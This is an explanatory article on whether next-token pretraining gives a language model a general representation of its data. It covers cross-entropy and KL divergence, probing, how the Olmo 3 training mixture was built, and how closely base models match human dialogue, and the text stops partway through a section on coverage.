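# Does next-token pretraining give a language model an all-purpose representation of its data?

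## What does it mean to call a pretrained language model general-purpose?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It gives frequent words their own token and splits rare words into several. The tokens before the one being predicted are the context, and GPT-2 can take in up to 1,024 of them at once.

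Next-token prediction is the training method. The model reads a context from a large collection of text, the corpus, and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that it would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. This process is repeated over billions of tokens and needs no human labelling, because the text already contains the correct next token.

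Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. A base model continues text and does little else. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own outputs). On a common account, pretraining gives a model the whole distribution of internet text and a general representation of it, and developers and users then narrow the model to a purpose by prompting, finetuning or distillation. Prompting changes only the input. Finetuning changes the pretrained model's weights by training it further on narrower data. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities or texts of an existing model, the teacher.

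### From tokens to vectors to probabilities

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper on the first GPT model, write the whole computation in three steps:

$$h_0 = UW_e + W_p, \qquad h_l = \text{block}(h_{l-1}), \qquad P(u) = \text{softmax}(h_n W_e^{T})$$

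Here $U$ stands for the tokens of the context. The table $W_e$ holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary, and $W_p$ adds a vector for the token's position. The vectors then pass through $n$ blocks. In each block, attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-1 has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers per position. Each block adds its results to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them. Researchers call the running sum across the blocks the residual stream, and a model's "representation" of a text usually means the vectors in it.

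At the end, the model compares the last vector with every token's vector, which gives one score $z_i$ per token. The softmax head turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training judges the model on these probabilities alone. Two models with very different vectors inside get the same loss if their probabilities agree.

### Measuring how far a model is from its data

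The data distribution is the set of probabilities with which texts occur in the source of the training data; the corpus is a finite sample from it. For a single context, let $p(x)$ be the probability that token $x$ follows in the source, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens that actually occur:

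$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

Nobody knows $p$ for natural text, so in practice developers average $-\log q$ over the tokens of the corpus. That average is the pretraining loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that a model pays for using its own probabilities in place of the true ones:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between the source's distribution and the model's is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose that after some context the source continues with "tea" half the time, and with "coffee" and "water" a quarter of the time each, while the model gives "tea" and "coffee" a quarter each and "water" a half. With logarithms to base 2, the model's cross-entropy is 1.75 bits. A model with the true probabilities would still have a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits, because the source itself is unpredictable.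 The KL divergence is the difference, 0.25 bits.

Older papers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy. GPT-1 reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its corpus, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. We can't tell from this figure alone how much of the uncertainty is in the text and how much is the model's error.

### How the claim arose

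GPT-1 appeared in June 2018, when most deep learning systems for language needed a large labelled dataset for every task. Radford and colleagues wanted "a universal representation that transfers with little adaptation". They pretrained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each task, they added one new linear layer on top of the last block's vector and finetuned the model on labelled examples, usually for three passes through the data. The finetuned models beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. Without pretraining, the same network did worse on every task, with an average score of 59.9 instead of 74.7.

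This is good evidence that pretraining gives the weights a useful starting point for finetuning. It is weaker evidence for a universal representation, because finetuning could rewrite the internal vectors for each task. Two smaller experiments in the paper test the representation more directly. When the researchers transferred only some of the pretrained layers, each additional layer helped, by up to 9% in total on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so the benefit did not come from the word vectors alone. They also tried some tasks without finetuning. To judge the sentiment of a sentence, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave more probability to "positive" or to "negative". Performance with these methods rose steadily during pretraining.

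With GPT-2, this side experiment became the main one. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a task is a conditional distribution, $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and that ordinary language can specify the task. Web pages contain many passages that quote a French sentence and then give the English, and a model has to translate to predict those passages well. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 GB of internet text. Given a document and questions about it, the model scored 55 on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on over 127,000 examples.

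The paper also gives a reason to expect this. If the training text contains tasks written out with their answers, then the supervised objective is the next-token objective evaluated on part of the sequence, so a model at the global minimum of the next-token objective is also at the minimum of the supervised one. But that minimum is hard to reach. All four sizes of GPT-2 still underfitted their training data, and in preliminary experiments with this simplified setup, models learned much more slowly than under explicit supervision.

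GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets without updating its weights. They gave the model an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), or an instruction with as many examples as the context would hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was the highest yet for a model answering without looking anything up, finetuned models included. GPT-3 did poorly even with examples on some other datasets, including some that test reading comprehension and inference between sentences. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern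 from its training.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (August 2021), for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because the term doesn't convey that these models are unfinished and need adaptation. They added that "we do not fully understand the nature or quality of the foundation". *Foundation models in brief* (2022), an overview, relays a stronger claim by IBM's vice president for research that such models turn data into a universal representation useful for many tasks.

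### Three claims under one name

The term "general-purpose" has come to cover three claims about pretrained language models. The first is that the target of next-token training is the full data distribution, so a model with the lowest possible loss would give every text the probability it has in the source. The second is that real trained models come close to that distribution. The third is that the vectors inside the model describe the text in a general way, usable for tasks that nobody trained the model on. Mathematics can settle most of the first claim. Researchers can test the second, with difficulty, from the model's outputs alone, while the third is about the model's internals.

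A language model can match the distribution of its data exactly without having a general representation of it. For example, a source might produce only correct sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, such as "37 + 45 = 82", with every pair equally likely and every number a single token. A lookup table with one row for each of the 10,000 pairs can give the right answer after the equals sign, and a few more rows cover the earlier positions. The table's KL divergence from the source is zero. But nothing in it represents the size of a number, so it wouldn't help anyone work out which of two numbers is larger, and changing the row for 37 + 45 would leave the row for 45 + 37 unchanged. A program that actually adds gives the same outputs but also contains quantities that other tasks could use.

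No lookup table could hold natural text. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token contexts, so a model with a limited number of weights must find regularities. Theory also gives grounds to expect that a good predictor tracks the hidden state of whatever process produces the text (its belief state). But compression does not guarantee that the regularities take a form other tasks can reuse. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small neural networks that draw the same image and found that their internal organisation differed radically depending on how they were produced. The paper hypothesises that large language models have the same problem, but results from image networks cannot establish this.

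A table large enough to match all internet text would also respond to prompts very well, because it would return whatever such text tends to contain next. GPT-3's success with prompting is therefore evidence about how closely the model matches its training text at least as much as about its representation. A model can also have a useful representation without a close match. GPT-1's pretrained layers helped with a range of tasks although it was trained on only 7,000 books, and GPT-2 answered questions while it still underfitted its data.

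### What a linear probe can show

To test a claim about internals, researchers need some way to read the vectors. The simplest is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Suppose the question is whether a model's vectors carry the tense of a sentence. A researcher runs the model on sentences of known tense, records the vector $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$, and leaves the model's weights untouched. The researcher then fits a small predictor to the recorded vectors, in the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research:

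$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted tense, the probe learns $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ from the examples, and $g$ turns the result into a class or a probability. We judge the probe by its accuracy on sentences not used to fit it, because a probe can fit its training examples without generalizing. For example, suppose the lookup table represents each sum as a list of 10,000 numbers, with a one at that sum's row and zeros elsewhere. A probe for whether the answer is even can then fit every row in its training set, but it does no better than chance on the remaining rows.

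High accuracy on new examples means that a simple readout can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. The survey points out that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Low accuracy is ambiguous, since the information may be absent or may be in a form that a linear predictor cannot extract. More powerful probes can extract more, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that they may infer features the network itself never uses. The same review reports a common view that a linear probe does find features the model uses. The probe's simplicity makes this more plausible, but only an intervention can test it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites work that used directions found by probes to steer a model's internal vectors. This is evidence that the directions play a causal role, which accuracy alone cannot show.

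A probe also tests only one property at a time, and someone has to choose that property. One probe may recover a sentence's tense from a model's vectors while another fails to recover whether the sentence is true. Probes can therefore show that a representation serves a range of purposes, but no list of probes can establish that it is all-purpose.

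## What distribution does next-token training aim at?

A language model predicts one token at a time, but together its predictions give a probability to every possible text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

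*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds its theory on this identity. Sampling tokens one at a time from the model's next-token probabilities produces each whole text with the probability on the left side of the identity.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the next-token losses over a text add up to the negative log-probability of the whole text. Let $p$ be the source's distribution over texts. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

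$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)]=H(p)+D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Training can reduce only the KL divergence, because the entropy $H(p)$, the loss of a model with the true probabilities, depends only on the source. The lowest possible expected loss is therefore $H(p)$, and only the data distribution reaches it. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, starts from the same equivalence. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a separate minimum for each context length $n$, which is the entropy of the next token given the preceding $n$ tokens.

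This settles where the minimum lies, but not whether a model with a limited number of weights gets there.

### The cost of leaving something out

Suppose that after some context, 80% of pages continue with A and 20% with B. The table gives the expected loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of five possible models.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of anything else | Loss (nats) |
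|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.552 |

The model with the true probabilities has the lowest average loss, 0.500 nats, which is the entropy. If a model instead gives A a probability of 0.95, its loss on the A pages falls from 0.22 to 0.05 nats, but its loss on the B pages rises from 1.61 to 3.00. Although only a fifth of the pages are B pages, that rise outweighs the saving on the rest. As B's probability shrinks further, each tenfold cut adds almost half a nat to the average loss and saves almost nothing on the A pages. A softmax head can't output an exact zero, so real losses stay finite, but if a model gives B almost no probability, the added loss on the B pages still outweighs any possible saving on the A pages.

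Inventing a continuation adds much less to the loss than dropping a real one. The model in the last row keeps A and B in the right proportion and gives 5% to continuations that never occur, which raises its loss by only 0.05 nats. An uncertain model therefore minimizes its expected loss by spreading probability over everything that might plausibly come next, even if some of it is wrong. (The KL divergence in the other direction, which some distillation methods use, has the opposite effect.) In principle, then, pretraining discourages a model from dropping minority continuations. Researchers use the term "coverage" for how well a model keeps them.

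### Common contexts count for more

The chain rule also splits the KL divergence between whole texts into one term for each context $c$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{c}p(c)\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability that a text begins with $c$. An error after a context that occurs a thousand times more often counts a thousand times more. At the exact minimum this weighting makes no difference, because every term is zero and the model is right about rare contexts too. But a model that can't bring every term to zero lowers its loss most by getting common material right, and a fact that bears on only a handful of contexts has almost no effect on the average.

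### The corpus has a minimum of its own

The derivation so far takes its average over the source, but training uses a finite corpus. If we put the corpus in place of the source, the same derivation gives a different minimum. A model with unlimited flexibility would give each token the share of times that it follows the context in the corpus:

$$\hat p(x\mid c)=\frac{\text{count}(c\text{ followed by }x)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

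The name for this minimiser comes from *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026), which describes it as a fully memorised model of the data. A string of 20 or more tokens rarely occurs twice in a corpus unless it is part of a duplicate. In training windows of 2,048 tokens, about 99% of positions have at least 20 tokens before them, and at almost all of these the minimiser gives probability 1 to the token that came next. If only one page in the corpus contains the context from the example above, and it continues with B, then the minimiser gives A probability 0. Its loss is close to zero on the corpus but infinite on the source. It is undefined for contexts that the corpus does not contain.

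*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) demonstrates the gap with artificial data from a random process whose entropy is known. After training on repeated data, every model had a training loss far below that entropy. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the process could not reach such a loss on new text, so the models must have memorised training data. The entropy of natural text is unknown, so developers check for memorisation on held-out text instead.

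Large training runs limit the problem by using most documents only once. The next batch is then new to the model, so its loss estimates the loss on the source distribution. The main run in *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, used 210 billion tokens from a corpus of 2.28 trillion, about 9% of one pass. *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how generalisation depends on the number of training sequences, their maximum length and the number of weights. Wang's results mostly concern the source distribution, which Wang calls an idealisation because finite-sample effects don't always vanish.

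### Tracing a model's predictions to corpus counts

Izzo asked how much of a real model's behaviour the corpus frequencies explain. Izzo tested Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data and training order are public, by measuring the total variation distance between a model's probabilities and the corpus frequencies. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two equal, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The sample held about 84,000 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens, chosen to cover short and long, rare and frequent contexts about equally.

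For 20% of these contexts the distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. Agreement generally grew with model size and training. The sample heavily overrepresents frequent contexts, so the 20% doesn't apply to ordinary text. The best matches were templates and boilerplate code. One of them, the marker that opens an answer on question-and-answer pages, occurs 7.2 million times and almost always has the same continuation.

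Many of the worst matches were contexts that occur only once or twice in the corpus. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the corpus frequencies put all the probability on a single next token. The 12-billion-parameter model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 470 equally likely tokens. Its prediction matches the corpus frequencies very poorly, but it is probably closer to the source, where many different words could follow.

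The model also did badly on some frequent contexts with many real continuations. For example, the opening of one kind of Java variable declaration occurs 14,151 times and is followed by many different names. The distance there was 0.79. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the distance rose with the entropy of the corpus frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model). Longer contexts reduced the problem. Izzo concludes that the models represent real uncertainty poorly even after training on plenty of examples.

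Another experiment gives evidence against simple memorisation. Pythia's training computed losses only for contexts that start at the beginning of a training window, so strictly speaking the minimiser should match frequencies counted from those contexts alone. But the models trained on the full corpus were just as close to frequencies counted from contexts that started 1 or 1,024 tokens later, so they had learned something that did not depend on position. Memorisation of exact windows did appear when Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches. That model fit the contexts at the start of the window much better than the others.

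Izzo also compared models of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The smallest models, with 70 million weights, differed more from one another than from the corpus frequencies. At the two larger sizes compared, the models were closer to one another than to the corpus frequencies. So training seems to settle on a smoothed version of those frequencies, although the models could also agree because they share a bias. All of these models are small by current standards, and the two largest Pythia models had misconfigured starting weights.

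### How developers build the distribution

The decomposition holds for any $p$, whatever process supplies the training text. For a real model, that process is a long series of choices by its developers, many of them secret. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that even models with public weights often come without the exact data mixture or filtering steps. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of such choices, for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI.

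The web text started as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long documents, text full of symbols or repetition, and anything that a classifier did not identify as English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original number. Deleting exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A final step removed long passages that occurred more than once, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

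Deduplication alone makes the target distribution very different from that of the web. A press release copied by a hundred thousand sites is a very probable text on the web, but it appears only once in a deduplicated corpus.

The developers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score. They trained the scoring classifier with instruction data, explanations from a Reddit forum, and conversations with chatbots as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad ones. A high score therefore means that a page resembles an explanation or a chatbot's answer.

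To set the proportions, they trained many small 30-million-weight models, each on 3 billion tokens in a different mix, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to benchmark tasks. They used the results to estimate which mix would do best overall, with a limit on how often any source could repeat. The chosen mix contains much more science, mathematics and software text than the natural one. Optimising for question answering, mathematics or coding alone gave different mixes. Within each topic, they also repeated the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. One example curve omits the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times.

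The next table compares the cleaned pool of text with the mix that Ettinger and colleagues used for pretraining. The last column divides the mix by the pool.

| Source | Pool (tokens) | Mix (tokens) | Share of mix | Mix ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 2.99 |
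| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.46 |
| Papers with LaTeX formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | 0.64 |

Changing the proportions can change the correct prediction. If source $s$ has weight $w_s$ and distribution $p_s$, the target after a context $c$ is

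$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{\sum_s w_s\,p_s(c)\,p_s(x\mid c)}{\sum_s w_s\,p_s(c)}$$

In the earlier example, suppose the pages continuing with A are ordinary web pages and those continuing with B are code. If a developer halves the web pages and triples the code, the ratio of 80 to 20 becomes 40 to 60, and B is now the more probable continuation. If only one source produces a context, that source's weight doesn't affect the correct prediction, only how much an error adds to the average loss. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, so being one nat worse than necessary on all of their text would raise a model's average loss by only about 0.0004 nats. Ettinger and colleagues similarly reason that small but valuable sources may have little effect in pretraining and are better saved for later.

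Other developers have drawn on much of the same web but made different choices, so their models aim at different distributions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web text for OLMo 2, the previous generation, came from the top 10% of pages by quality score. The largest OLMo 2 model went through its mix one and a half times. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it web text, in which each source's weight is set by its size on disk. Its developers did not remove the overlap between their two web collections, so a page in both counts twice.

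Context length also limits the distribution that training aims at. In pretraining, Olmo 3's developers joined documents end to end and cut the result into windows of 8,192 tokens. A context can therefore contain the end of an unrelated document, and a book is split across windows. Training at this stage doesn't directly constrain predictions from longer contexts.

### The last stages of pretraining

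Developers now usually end pretraining with a stage, often called midtraining, that uses smaller, selected datasets. For Olmo 3 this stage used 100 billion tokens, of which about 57.5 billion came from sources labelled synthetic. These sources include mathematics problems with solutions, rewritten code, questions and answers based on Reddit posts and Wikipedia passages, and worked reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the reasoning, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. Part of the target distribution at this stage is therefore the output of other language models.

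The decomposition assumes one fixed distribution, but a model trained in stages has a different target at each stage, and the latest can affect the model far more than its share of the tokens suggests. Midtraining used less than 2% of the tokens for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, yet it raised average scores from 23.5 to 59.8 in math and from 19.8 to 31.9 in code. In a smaller test, the developers left the special markers of chat transcripts in the midtraining data. The resulting models produced these markers in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

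The developers also had to compromise between abilities when choosing the final midtraining mix. A model trained on a mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 65.9 on generative question answering, while one trained on a mix without those materials scored 27.5 and 72.5.

Other projects differ in the size and content of these stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in the later ones, which therefore made up 29% of the total. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes Portuguese models whose continued pretraining used 30% to 40% synthetic text, repeated two or three times. The midtraining data in *Closing the Loop* include the training examples, but not the test questions, of several benchmarks later used to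 test its models. Olmo 3's developers searched their midtraining data for both benchmark training examples and test questions, and removed the matches.

Olmo 3 then went through one more stage, which extended its context to 65,536 tokens. This stage used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About a third of the text came from long documents, some with synthetic exercises inserted, such as counting how often a word occurs. The rest came from the midtraining mix, because training mostly on long documents made the model worse at short tasks.

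Benchmark scores reveal little about which of these distributions a model has learned. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared three midtraining runs of 10 billion tokens from the same checkpoint. The runs used real web text, synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents, or a mixture of the two, each alongside the same mathematics data. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 37.3% to 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9% respectively, even though web pages and question-and-answer lists are very different distributions.

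## How closely does a trained base model match that distribution?

Because the entropy of natural text is unknown, the pretraining loss gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token could be 0.1 nats or 1 nat away from the data distribution. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that in general researchers can't estimate the KL divergence from samples of text either.

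The true probabilities are known for artificial data, and in distillation the teacher model supplies them. For natural text, Izzo's comparison with corpus counts is the closest substitute, but it works only for contexts that occur often.

The older approach is to extrapolate. Researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve such as

$$L(P,T)=E+\frac{a}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{T^{\beta}}$$

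where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and it serves as an estimate of the entropy. DeepMind's 2022 scaling study, which introduced the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, put $E$ at 1.69 nats per token. On that fit, about 0.25 nats of Chinchilla's own loss were avoidable. Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the curve to data reconstructed from the study and got about 1.82. The two estimates of the entropy thus differ by half of the gap that the first one was supposed to reveal. Both also assume that a large enough model of this kind would reach the true distribution. If it wouldn't, $E$ contains some of the KL divergence as well.

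### Human text against a model's own samples

Another test compares the model's perplexity on human text with its perplexity on text it generates. If the model matched its source exactly, the two perplexities would be the same, because both kinds of text would come from the same distribution.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested which models best imitate human users in dialogue. Developers often simulate users when they train and test chatbots. The researchers compared base models of 7 to 24 billion weights with their post-trained versions on five English corpora. One consists of Reddit discussions, and two (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat) contain real conversations with chatbots. In the other two, people worked with a partner on a set task, such as booking a restaurant (MultiWOZ) or planning an itinerary (DialOp).

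Each test context was a conversation cut off just before a particular person's next turn. A base model continued the transcript, while a post-trained model was instructed to continue as the user. Every model wrote eight continuations per context, for 1,024 contexts from each of the first three corpora, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp. The next table gives the perplexities on Reddit.

| Model | Base: human text | Base: own samples | Post-trained: human text | Post-trained: own samples |
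|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 17.9 | 36.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 23.3 | 129.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |

The post-trained models assign far more probability to their own text than to human-written text. For Qwen3 8B, perplexity on human-written text is more than 30 times perplexity on the model's own text. The base models' perplexities on the two kinds of text are much closer, and Kang and colleagues describe them as near parity.

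That description overstates the match. If a model matched the distribution exactly, its perplexities on human text and on its own text would differ only by sampling noise. For the Mistral base model, the difference between 10.7 and 17.2 is 0.47 nats per token. On WildChat, its perplexity is 3.6 on human text and 9.0 on its own, a difference of 0.92 nats. On four of the five corpora, every base model finds its own text less predictable than human text, as we would expect if the models spread their probability too widely, an error that adds little to the training loss. Some of the human text may also have been in the training data, which would lower its perplexity. On DialOp, the four Qwen base models show the opposite pattern.

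A model can have the same perplexity on human text as on its own output and still not match the distribution of human text. For example, a model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability in every context would have a perplexity of 50,257 on both, but it would generate gibberish.

### Comparing whole utterances

Kang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, MAUVE, which compares two collections of text. An embedding model turns each utterance into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the human and generated vectors together into bins. MAUVE then compares the fraction of human utterances that fall in each bin with the fraction of generated utterances that do. It combines two KL divergences, one that grows when the model misses regions of human text and one that grows when it produces text people rarely write. A score of 1 means the fractions match in every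 bin. The table gives each base model's score, followed by the score of its post-trained version.

| Model | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.09 |
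| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.08 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.49 |

The base model scores higher in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Most base models reach 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the chatbot conversations, but none gets above 0.71 on the two task corpora. People in the task conversations were following a list of goals, and the models were given the list too, but the way people reveal such goals over a conversation seems harder to reproduce than the style of a Reddit comment.

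A score near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because MAUVE pools the utterances without regard to which conversation each belongs to. A program that answered every conversation with a human reply from a different one would get a perfect score.

Another weakness is that Kang and colleagues' MAUVE scores rely on embeddings of raw text, which can hide large differences in behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulated users, nearly all of them post-trained models, with real users in WildChat. When they embedded the raw text, every simulator looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary. They then had a language model describe how each user behaved (how they made requests, gave background or reacted to answers, for example) and embedded the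 descriptions instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, was now 0.25 to 0.66 between simulated and real users, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 between two groups of real users. A linear classifier could tell simulated users from real ones with at least 90.9% accuracy. The study gives little direct evidence about base models, although in a preliminary test on writing tasks a small Qwen base model was closer to real users than its post-trained version.

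Kang and colleagues also compared models with people on behaviour. They labelled what each MultiWOZ turn does, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks, and compared sequences of up to three turns. Random halves of the human corpus resembled each other more than any model resembled the humans. Base models were closer to people than their post-trained versions in most cases, but in both Qwen2.5 pairs the post-trained version was closer.

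Another comparison measured how often users mentioned the preferences DialOp gives them, such as wanting outdoor seating. When the assistant greeted the user and asked how they were, the person and the base model said only that they were fine, while the post-trained model brought up two of its assigned preferences. Across model families, post-trained models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because base models tend to paraphrase their preferences, which makes them harder for the annotating model to detect.

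The base models' continuations were also more varied than those of the post-trained models. By one measure, eight continuations of a Reddit thread amounted to 6.2 to 6.5 distinct ones for the base models, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 after post-training. The corpus has only one human reply per context, so we can't tell from this whether the base models are as varied as people or more so.

The paper lists several ways base models' dialogue still differs from human dialogue. The models sometimes drift out of the conversation's domain, and over long contexts they may lose track of what the person wanted. They also have difficulty imitating less knowledgeable people, reproducing many typical human mistakes but usually at a lower rate. In simulated personality surveys, traits correlate more strongly than they do in real people.

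To reduce the first two problems, Kang and colleagues built "tandem" models, in which a base model writes several candidates and a post-trained model selects one without editing it. On MultiWOZ, a tandem with the Mistral base model raised the MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87, but one with the Qwen3 14B base model lowered it from 0.71 to 0.40. They acknowledge that none of their measures is definitive and rely on the agreement among them. That agreement is fairly good evidence that base models match the distribution better than post-trained models do, but it doesn't establish how close the match is. All of these models are also far smaller than the largest current ones.

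### Coverage: how often the model badly underrates a real response

The KL divergence and MAUVE each summarise a whole distribution in one number. For many purposes, it matters more whether the model gives a reasonable probability to each response the source would produce. In best-of-$N$ sampling, for example, a developer draws $N$ responses and keeps the one that scores highest, such as one that passes a test. This works only if the $N$ responses are likely to include a good one.

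Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ drawn from the source,

$$\text{Cov}_N(p\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the source's responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability. Despite the name, a low value is good. If a response has a probability of 1% in the source and 0.001% in the model, the ratio is 1,000, so the response counts as a failure for every $N$ up to 1,000. A developer would need about a thousand times as many samples to find it with the model as with the source.

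A small KL divergence guarantees good coverage. For $N$ above $e$,

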